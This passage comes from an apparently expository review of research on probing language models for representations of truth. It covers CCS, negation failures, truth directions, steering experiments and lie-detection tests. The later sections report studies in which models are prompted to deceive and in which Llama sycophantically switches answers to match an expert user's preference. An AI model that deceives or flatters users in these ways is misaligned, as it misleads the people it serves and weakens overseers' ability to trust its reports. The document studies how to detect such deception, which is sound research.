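Azaria and Mitchell's training sentences contained few negations, so their probe might have detected something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief, raised this possibility in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023).

They repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and 10,000 additional sentences about capital cities. They then negated some of the sentences about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. For each topic below, the first two rows give the accuracy of probes fitted only on the original sentences about other topics.

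| Test sentences | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, after some training on negations | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, after some training on negations | 57% | 63% | 60% |

Herrmann and Levinstein later described the result for facts as a fall in accuracy from over 80% to 40–60%, though the lowest figures are 37%. On negated sentences, five of the six probes that had not been trained on negations did worse than guessing.

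Scores below 50% suggest that the probes partly ignored the "not." If a probe ignored the word entirely, its 82% accuracy on plain facts would become about 18% on negated ones, because negating a sentence reverses the correct answer. A probe that labeled every negated sentence false would score about 50%. The actual scores lie between these two figures, so the probes may have been doing some of both.

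To see whether training on negations would help, Levinstein and Herrmann fitted new probes on all the original sentences, including the facts (for example, "The earth orbits the sun," labeled true), and on 550 negated sentences about companies. The new probes still scored only 53–60% on negated facts, but negations made up only about 3% of their training set. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations would probably produce better probes, but they expect it would still be unclear whether the probes track truth or another property, such as being both true and commonly believed.

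They also tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations as the pairs. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, a small neural network probe gave plain sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which gives a low loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains the word.

Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this. It works for a weighted-sum probe, because both groups then have an average of zero in every direction. But a neural network can still use other differences, such as how widely each group's activations spread. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* credits Daniel Filan with pointing out that the weighted-sum probes could not separate negated sentences from plain ones. Those probes nevertheless found directions with a low loss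 and no relation to truth. Their failure is worse for CCS, because Burns and colleagues had mostly used weighted-sum probes.

### Any yes-or-no feature will do

The case for CCS depended on the idea that few features of a text other than truth would satisfy its loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy it.

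Let *h* be 1 for questions that contain the letter "z" and 0 for those that don't. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text the score *h* and the "No" text the score 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two scores is always 0. The probe's output is "yes" for exactly the questions that contain a "z", and its loss is as low as possible.

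A second proof shows that a probe's answers can be changed to any others without changing its loss. The proof replaces each of the two scores with one minus that score for every question whose answer should change. It uses a corrected version of the loss's second term, which treats scores near 1 as just as confident as scores near 0.

These proofs do not show that a weighted-sum probe could detect the letter "z" from a model's activations, or that fitting would produce one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted features in the texts to see what CCS would find. They compared it with two standard methods that extract the main pattern in the differences between paired activations and ignore whether the scores add up to 1.

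In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used pairs of texts to ask Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, whether a film review was positive or negative. They ended both texts in each pair with "Banana" or both with "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

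The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might detect only whether the last word of the text matches the word in Alice's opinion. This would explain the result more simply than a confusion of truth with belief, since comparing two words has nothing to do with what anyone believes.

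A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test item. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topic of a text correctly unless it was about a company. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on the other topics. The other two methods usually found the correct topic.

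The results also depended on the model. With T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been further trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's stated opinion several times before the probes reliably tracked it, and her dislike of companies had little effect. They didn't test whether more emphasis would have changed that.

They conclude that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the texts in a pair, and CCS then finds the next most obvious, which may not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues' own results also suggest that the loss contributes little. One of the standard methods, which uses the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, reached 70.1% on their questions, compared with 71.2%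 for CCS.

Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly as consistent as the truth. The paper's experiments involve only one invented character, so they don't establish this. But the argument is a good reason to doubt that adding more rules of logic to the loss would fix the method.

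### The probe in the pigeon's place

These failures resemble those of animals that had learned rules for particular displays, with the probe corresponding to the animal. Azaria and Mitchell's probes had learned something more general than Farrer's chimpanzees had, since they worked on new topics. They were closer to the pigeons that had learned one rule per picture, because they could handle new topics in a familiar sentence form but not negated sentences.

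CCS is more like Wright's experiment, where a detail of the procedure determined what the pigeons learned. In the experiments with "Banana" and with companies, the random starting weights determined which feature a probe found. Choosing the probe with the lowest loss wouldn't reliably find the right one, because a probe for the wrong feature can have an equally low loss.

When a pigeon fails a transfer test, the failure is evidence about the pigeon, but a truth probe is separate from the model, so its failure may mean only that the probe missed something the model represents. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a simple probe fitted with labels still found the right answers despite the distractions. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negations may also have been too few, like the 32 pictures after which pigeons still showed no transfer. Later researchers found a geometric explanation for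 the failure on negated sentences, and the classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

### Results on the five tests

| Test | Azaria and Mitchell's probes | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Partial pass: well above chance, but for OPT 71% on new topics against 86% on training sentences | Mostly passed, with similar accuracy on new tasks |
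| New sentence forms | Failed on negated sentences | Failed on simple sentences paired with their negations |
| Separation from rival properties | Failed for sentence polarity; weak evidence against likelihood | Failed for planted words and for Alice's stated opinion |
| Use by the model | Not tested | Not tested |
| True versus believed | Not tested | Not passed: nearly half of the probes followed Alice on companies |

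Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market to explain why use needs its own test. Someone could make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says, as a probe might do with a model's activations, but he wouldn't believe those forecasts or use them to choose his own investments.

These experiments support at most the information claim, and Azaria and Mitchell's probes support it only for sentences like those tested. For CCS, the better evidence comes from the comparison probes fitted with labels, which were considerably more accurate on the same activations. The information claim is enough for some purposes. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge to their training data, still uses Azaria and Mitchell's method to score the four possible answers to a multiple-choice question and pick the highest. A probe that can't handle "not"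 can still be useful there, as long as all four answers are negated or none are.

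## Truth directions across topics, sentence forms and difficulty

The first truth probes failed on negated sentences. Either language models have no marker of truth that applies to both affirmative and negated sentences, or they have one and those probes had found something else. Researchers have tried to settle this by testing whether probes transfer to increasingly difficult cases, first negated sentences, then exam questions, and most recently statements that the model has to count or calculate to check.

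### Cities, translations and sizes

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements so simple that their models had almost certainly learned the facts. The statements were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or how two numbers compare, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also made negated versions, and versions that joined two statements with "and" or "or". They tested Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

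In the false sentences about city locations, they used each country as often as it appeared in the true sentences, so a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. In the sentences with "and", they made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that the whole sentence was true half the time (1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2).

To find out where to read the activations, they compared two prompts that differed in one word. One ended by asking whether it is true that Chicago is in Canada, and the other asked the same about Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying the activations over the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect. By then the model has processed the whole statement but not yet the request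 for an answer.

Reading at the full stop also prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising the last word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) left the full stop out and found that a truth direction scored an average AUROC of 0.534 across six models at the input layer, before the models had computed anything. With the full stop, the score at that layer is exactly 0.5, which is chance.

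Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well between topics. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which share almost no wording with the comparisons. Fitting the probes on statements with "smaller" as well as "larger" helped. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two words, so a probe fitted on one kind of statement could easily learn a feature whose relation to truth reverses on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction.

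Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes were detecting likely text. They had a Llama model generate 10,000 passages that made no particular factual claim, and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. A probe fitted on these passages did well on Spanish translations, where a statement's truth correlated with its log probability at 0.95. It did worse than guessing on sets where the correlation was negative. Among negated city sentences, for example, the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes fitted on both plain and negated city sentences, by contrast, worked better on negated translations. Likelihood can't explain that, because the unlikely sentences in that set are mostly true.

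### Steering from "FALSE" to "TRUE"

Next, they tested whether the models used these directions. They gave the model two labelled translations and a third for it to label, then shifted the activations at the end of the third along a truth direction. They measured the effect like this:

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Here D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over true statements, false statements, or false statements after the shift. If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels shifted false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real true ones. The same calculation works in the other direction. These are the effects for directions that Marks and Tegmark found by subtracting averages:

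| Direction fitted on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities thus changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. Weighted-sum probes classified the translations about as accurately, but steering along their directions often had much less effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model and the city sentences, the effects were only 0.33 and 0.52. Marks and Tegmark suggest that fitting tilts a weighted-sum probe away from other properties that overlap with truth. This would help the probe classify statements, but it would no longer point in the direction along which truth varies.

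They acknowledge that the last row of the table is awkward for their argument. The direction for likely text classifies truth poorly in general, yet steering along it was fairly effective. They steered only on affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so making a translation seem likelier could also make the model label it "TRUE". Repeating the experiment with negated translations would separate the effects of truth and likelihood. They also say their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from common belief.

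### A second direction that flips

Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the trouble with "not" in *Truth is Universal*. In their account, a statement's truth shifts the model's activations along two directions at once:

a = μ + τg + τpf

Here *a* is the list of activations, and μ is their average over statements on the topic. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, *g*, is the same for affirmative and negated statements, while the other direction, *f*, reverses when the statement is negated.

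Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *g* = (1, 0) and *f* = (0, 2). Four sentences about Paris would then look like this:

| Sentence | τ | p | Activations minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| "Paris is in Japan" | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) |

The first number is positive for the two true sentences. The second is positive for the two sentences that mention France, so it depends on whether the words belong together and is unaffected by the "not". On affirmative sentences alone, each number separates true from false perfectly, so training on only those sentences gives a probe no basis for choosing between them.

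A probe with weights β gives a statement the following score, apart from a constant:

β · (a − μ) = τ(β · g + p β · f)

If the probe has learned only the second direction, then β · g is 0 and β · f is some positive number *c*, so the score is τ*pc*. For affirmative statements *p* is 1, so true ones score *c* and false ones score −*c*, and the AUROC is 1. For negated statements *p* is −1, so true ones score −*c* and false ones score *c*. Every false negated statement then ranks above every true one, and the AUROC is 0.

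Most real probes pick up some of both directions. For affirmative statements, the average for true ones minus the average for false ones is 2(g + f). A probe that uses this difference gives negated statements the score 2τ(g + f) · (g − f) = 2τ(|g|² − |f|²). It therefore works on negated statements if *g* is longer than *f*, and reverses if *f* is longer, as it would in the example above. If the two are about equal in length, it does little better than guessing, like several of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested.

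Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, fitted on both kinds, reached 0.954 on negated statements about facts outside its training set.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several Llama and Gemma models, and isolated *g* by fitting a classifier on both kinds of statement. But *g* might not be a single feature either. When Bürger summarised the paper on the Alignment Forum, a reader suggested that *g* could be a mixture of narrower features, some of which might reverse on, say, French text. Bürger agreed that they could not rule this out because they could not test every kind of new statement, but pointed out that *g*, learned from a small set of simple sentences, had worked on unseen topics and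 sentence types.

### Larger models and exam questions

Yuntai Bao and colleagues suspected that whether a probe can handle negation depends more on the model than on the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, they trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of those statements, using eight Llama models. The probes transferred to the negations on none of the topics in the 7-billion-parameter models, four in each of the middle-sized models, five in the 70-billion-parameter base model and all six in its chat version. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is informative, but they counted any AUROC above chance (0.5) as successful transfer, and they probed only one layer in each model.

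As a control, they also tested four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the probes scored only between 0.50 and 0.58 on this copy, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

Probes fitted on simple statements also transferred to questions. Bao and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and paired each with its right answer and a wrong one. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and generally better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. Adding five solved questions to the prompt helped, and it helped almost as much when three of the five solutions were wrong. The probes seemed to respond to whether the final answer was correct rather than to the general reliability of the text.

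In a more practical test, Bao and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the incorrect ones. Bao and colleagues did no steering. They think their probes probably detect an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

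### Layer by layer

The importance of the choice of layer becomes clear in the work of Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They fitted a separate probe at every layer of four chat models, two from the Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family, with between 2 and 9 billion weights. They used nine tasks. The last column gives the results for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when they fitted and tested a probe on the same task:

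| What the model must do | Example of a true statement | Where a probe works |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact | Paris is in France | Early layers onwards |
| Handle a negation | Paris is not in Australia | Early layers onwards |
| Combine two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers onwards |
| Count among two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers onwards |
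| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Count twice among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late layers, and only partly |
| Do one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Do two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, and less well |
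| Do three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, and less well still |

The model has 32 layers. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on plain city sentences classified other plain city sentences almost perfectly. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the same probes to negated city sentences, the AUROC was close to 0 from the fourth layer to the tenth, meaning the probes nearly always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on negated sentences too. They had never been trained on the word "not", so the improvement came from a change in the model's activations.

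Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's directions. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the direction that flips, whose share was falling.

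Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two directions as a stage in processing. On their account, early layers represent the association between "Paris" and "France", and later layers combine it with the "not" to compute whether the sentence is true. At layer 12 the first signal has not yet faded and the second is already strong, so anyone who examines only that layer finds two equally important directions. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The directions separating true from false sentences about cities were opposite for plain and negated sentences in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally the same.

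The evidence supports this reading for these models and simple facts. Bürger's formula still fits this reading, since it describes layer 12 as it stands and the other layers if the relative sizes of *g* and *f* are changed. The timing may also vary between models. Vicidomini found an almost complete reversal at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about halfway through the model.

It also complicates Bao and colleagues' conclusion about capability. They read the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two directions may have been nearly balanced, and found transfer on only four of six topics. A later layer might have shown better transfer, so some of the apparent advantage of larger models could come from the choice of layer.

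Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026) go further in *Truth as a Trajectory* by using only the changes in activations from each layer to the next. Their method outperformed ordinary probes on tests of reasoning and question answering. They argue that ordinary probes tend to learn surface patterns of wording.

### Counting and calculating

Even in late layers, the probes worked poorly on harder statements. At layer 25, the probe fitted on plain city sentences worked on negated and combined ones, but not on statements that required counting among five or six cities. Fitting a probe on an easier counting task didn't help much. A probe fitted on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the five-city statements.

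The two-city task has a shortcut, which may explain the gap. If a statement says that exactly two of two cities are in France, the model can check whether both are, without counting. Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four cities and found that most of the drop came between two cities and three, where the shortcut stops working.

Probe performance declined similarly on arithmetic. A probe fitted on sums with one operation did well on other one-operation sums, worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. A probe fitted on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums. This boundary between easy and hard statements appeared in all four models.

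Transfer in the other direction was much better. The probe fitted on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of city statement that require no counting, including the negated ones. An average that high means it scored at least 0.88 on the negated statements. The sums contain no cities and no negations, and Marks and Tegmark had found that the true sentences in their negated city set tended to be less likely text than the false ones. It is hard to see how a probe that detected only likely text, or only words that belong together, could have scored this well.

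### Telling the model to judge

The probes described so far read activations while the model processed a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The added text changed the truth directions substantially. For the simplest city statements, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, although probes fitted under differently worded questions closely resembled one another.

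A probe fitted on bare statements could therefore fail when the question was present. But when Poulis and colleagues included the question in both fitting and testing, probes transferred better from arithmetic to cities. The average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes fitted on one-operation sums, and from a weak result to 0.96 for those fitted on two operations. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes fitted on counting tasks.

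They used several controls to find the cause. When they replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, "Green table running bright", or with an instruction to read the sentence, the directions changed less and transfer did not improve. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference. But when they kept the question and removed "Answer", the directions again resembled those for bare statements. The effect seems to require both a request for a judgement and a place to give it.

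At "Answer:", the probe may be reading the verdict the model is about to output. This would explain the better transfer, because the model would output the same "yes" for a correct sum as for a correct location. It would also make the probe weaker evidence that the model has a marker of truth whether or not anyone asks. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) proposes a way to separate the judgement from the form of the reply. The method compares activations for the same item under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No" or to answer "True" or "False", finds the directions that change consistently, and removes them from the probe.

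A request for a judgement also helps when a false statement isn't the last thing in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put true and false statements into conversations and tested two models with about 8 billion weights each. Probes fitted on isolated statements worked well if the conversation ended with the statement, but very poorly if small talk followed. Probes transferred much better from short to long conversations when both ended with a request to classify the conversation for truth and lies. A request to count the conversation's letters also helped, but less. The models probably processed the false statement with or without a request, but carried little information about its truth to the final token, the only one the probes read, unless the request made that information relevant.

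### A missing concept or a missing answer?

The failures on counting and arithmetic could mean that these models have no general marker of truth, only separate markers for different kinds of statement. But a model with a general marker would also fail if it had not worked out the answers, because it could not mark the statements as true or false. Similarly, a person can understand what it would mean for 7,387 × 46 = 339,802 to be true without being able to tell at a glance whether it is.

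The models in these experiments had little opportunity to work anything out, because they processed each statement once, without writing down intermediate steps, and the probe read the result at the final token. Even probes fitted on the hardest tasks often did badly on those same tasks. With the question "Is the following correct?", a probe fitted on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on other three-operation sums. This suggests that the information was missing rather than stored in an unfamiliar direction.

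Vicidomini's results also suggest that a truth direction works better on facts the model knows. A single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on well-known facts and 0.792 on more obscure ones, for which the model could give the right answer only 32% of the time.

Poulis and colleagues argue against this explanation for the five-city statements. A probe fitted on those statements scored 0.82, so they argue that the two-city probe's failure can't come from the model's inability to do the task. The score is reasonable evidence that the five-city probe uses some separate source of information, but 0.82 is far from perfect. The model may have only a rough estimate of how many cities match. A probe fitted on five-city statements could learn to use that estimate even if the model never computes a definite truth value for a general marker to reflect.

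The obvious check is to ask the model whether each statement is true, under the same conditions and without letting it write out its reasoning. If it does no better than guessing, a probe's failure is no evidence about how it represents truth. If it answers correctly while the probe ranks the same statements wrongly, then either the probe has missed the marker or the model reaches the answer some other way. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct. A second check is to let the model write out its working before the probe reads the activations. If the probe fitted on city sentences then succeeded on three-operation sums, it would have failed earlier because the model had not done the calculation.

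### The verdict on the five tests

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Passed for simple statements | Probes fitted on comparisons of numbers worked on Spanish translations, and probes fitted on sums worked on cities |
| New sentence forms | Partial pass | Negation causes no reversal in the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but transfer is poor for counting and for text that continues after the statement |
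| Separation from rival properties | Passed for likelihood and polarity; not tested for majority opinion | Probes ranked true negated sentences above false ones, although the true ones tend to be less likely |
| Use by the model | Partial pass | Steering changed the labels of affirmative translations, but so did steering towards likely text |
| True versus believed | Not tested | No statement in these sets was true but widely disbelieved, or false but held by a particular person |

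The information claim is secure for simple facts. Good evidence also supports most of the general representation claim for these facts, provided that researchers read late enough layers or include negated sentences when they fit the probe. The failures on harder statements count against that claim only if the models had worked out the answers. A more serious problem is that a marker of majority opinion could have produced nearly all of these results. This includes the results on negated sentences, because most people also accept that Paris is not in Japan.

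## Truth directions across kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Statements about cities, Spanish words and sums have different subjects, but all are plain matters of fact. People also call a statement true because of what a word means, what follows from a premise, or what happens in a novel. A model may also output falsehoods for different reasons, such as a prompt telling it to deceive or a user insisting on the wrong answer. If a model has one general marker of truth, a probe for that marker should work in all these cases.

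### One boundary or many

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a single probe on more than 40 datasets and tested it on other tasks and subjects. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but training on varied datasets made probes transfer much more reliably. Liu and colleagues concluded that a universal boundary between true and false may exist inside the model.

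*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, supports the opposite view. Their probes for errors in a model's answers transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall. When the skills differed, the probes did no better than a simple check of the model's confidence. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), by Azizian and colleagues, found that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports similar results for three sets of exam and trivia questions in five models. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, no pair of directions scored above 0.31, and most scored below 0.17.

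In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides could be right. They hypothesize that a model has some directions that separate true from false for every kind of statement, some that do so for only one kind, and some in between. A probe fitted on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail on another kind even though a general direction exists.

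They also think perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look. Activations in their model are lists of 8,192 numbers, but they vary along fewer than 100 directions to any important degree. Two probes can differ wildly in directions where the activations hardly vary, and this makes no difference to how they sort statements. Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes with a measure that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most:

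similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / (√(w_A · Σw_A) × √(w_B · Σw_B))

w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations for the test statements, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. Suppose the activations had three uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and the probes had weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Ordinary cosine similarity is 1/10 = 0.1, so the probes look almost perpendicular. The measure that uses Σ gives 100/109, or about 0.92.

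Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The high figure is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe sorts those statements almost perfectly, any probe with closely matching scores must sort them well too. The measure does show that Azizian and colleagues' perpendicular directions were poor evidence of separate markers, but a better measure of angle doesn't change the fact that their probes also transferred badly.

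### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with five kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example of a true statement or acceptable act |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
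| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the statements of the first four kinds, and Ying and colleagues removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. They presented each statement as the studied model's reply to "Please tell me a fact". The ethical items came from an existing collection of short descriptions of actions, to which the studied model's reply was "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

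A probe fitted on any one kind of truth worked well on the others. For example, one fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The probes also worked on some tests that used the model's own replies in scenarios that encouraged it to deceive, such as by concealing insider trading.

This transfer is broader than transfer from statements about cities to statements about sums, but the statements don't rule out two other properties that a probe could be detecting instead of truth. Ying and colleagues produced false statements by asking Gemini to negate true ones in various ways, including by adding "not". The word should therefore be more common in false statements, and a probe could gain some accuracy by detecting it. Detecting it would help less on the ethical items, where "This is not wrong" is often the right reply.

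Majority opinion is a bigger problem. Gemini was instructed to write simple, uncontroversial claims, and the ethical items reflect widely shared judgements. Frodo is fictional, so it is not literally true that he took the Ring to Mordor, but everyone who knows the story accepts that he did. One would expect a direction that marks the accepted answer to transfer from chemistry to claims about Frodo, perhaps more than one that marks literal truth.

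### Two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. They asked Llama multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and medicine and recorded its answers. They asked again, adding a short biography in which the user claimed to be an expert and stated a preferred answer. If Llama had first chosen (A) but switched to (D) because the user preferred (D), they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user preferred (A) and Llama answered (A).

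Llama gave in only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been less confident. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which it had been fairly confident or, in a second version, those it had answered correctly at first. The results were similar.

For another set, called expectation-inverted, Ying and colleagues took true and false statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell and put them after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies and the false ones as honest.

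Probes fitted on any one of the five ordinary kinds failed on both sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe fitted on all the data did about as well on each set as the best probe fitted for that set alone. Ying and colleagues took this as proof that general truth directions exist.

A perfect truth probe would score 0 under the expectation-inverted labels, because it ranks true statements above false ones and would therefore rank every "lie" above every "honest" statement. A probe that detects only compliance with the user would score 1 under the same labels. It would score 0.5 on the sycophancy set, where the user gets the answer they prefer in both the honest and the dishonest cases.

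| What the probe detects | Five ordinary kinds | Sycophancy | Expectation-inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1, where Llama's first answer was right | 0 |
| Compliance with the user | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| How likely the reply is in its context | High | Probably high | Probably high |
| *Result: fitted on one ordinary kind* | High | About 0.55 | About 0.55 |
| *Result: fitted on everything* | High | High | High |

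An AUROC of 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set means that the probes ranked a false statement above a true one only slightly more often than the reverse, so they were not close to working as truth probes. Ying and colleagues give one rough figure for both sets, so the exact value for this set may differ, but it is far from both 0 and 1. The probes may have been detecting a mixture of truth and compliance, or the strange prompt may have disrupted whatever they detect.

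Transfer in the other direction is more informative. Probes fitted on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds. Probes that had learned to detect compliance should have scored near 1, because a true statement complies with a request for a fact, while probes that had learned to detect falsehood should have scored near 0. The result is closer to 0, so some of the ordinary difference between true and false evidently remains when the prompt asks for dishonesty.

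But this control is flawed because dishonest people often say true things, so a true statement hardly breaks an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. von Klinski and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the same model, in which the right answer is in the wrong kind of brackets. A probe that tracks truth should score 1 on this test, and one that tracks compliance should score 0. A probe fitted on plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.07. Seven of the eight other probes based on earlier designs scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The eighth scored 0.956, but it scored 0 when truth conflicted with a character's belief.

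Ying and colleagues also cite *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) for the similar result that when a model is prompted to deceive, probe outputs match the answer it was told to give.

The last row of the table is even harder to reconcile with a general truth direction. The probe fitted on everything has to rank false statements above true ones to do well on the expectation-inverted set, so it can't be a truth probe. It can't be a pure compliance probe either, because that would score 0.5 on sycophancy. Either it combines several signals or it detects some other property. That property could be likelihood, since a prompt to pretend to be dishonest makes false statements more likely, and Llama probably assigns a higher probability to an answer when the user agrees with it than when the user contradicts it.

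### Did Llama lie to the expert?

The probes may have transferred poorly to sycophancy because they followed the user's opinion, which would give a score of 0.5. The user may also have persuaded Llama. If Llama switches from (A) to (D) because a professor of physics prefers (D), it isn't necessarily lying. It may now take (D) to be true, and a probe that tracks what Llama takes to be true would score (D) high. Filtering for confident answers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Llama could be confident and still defer to a professor.

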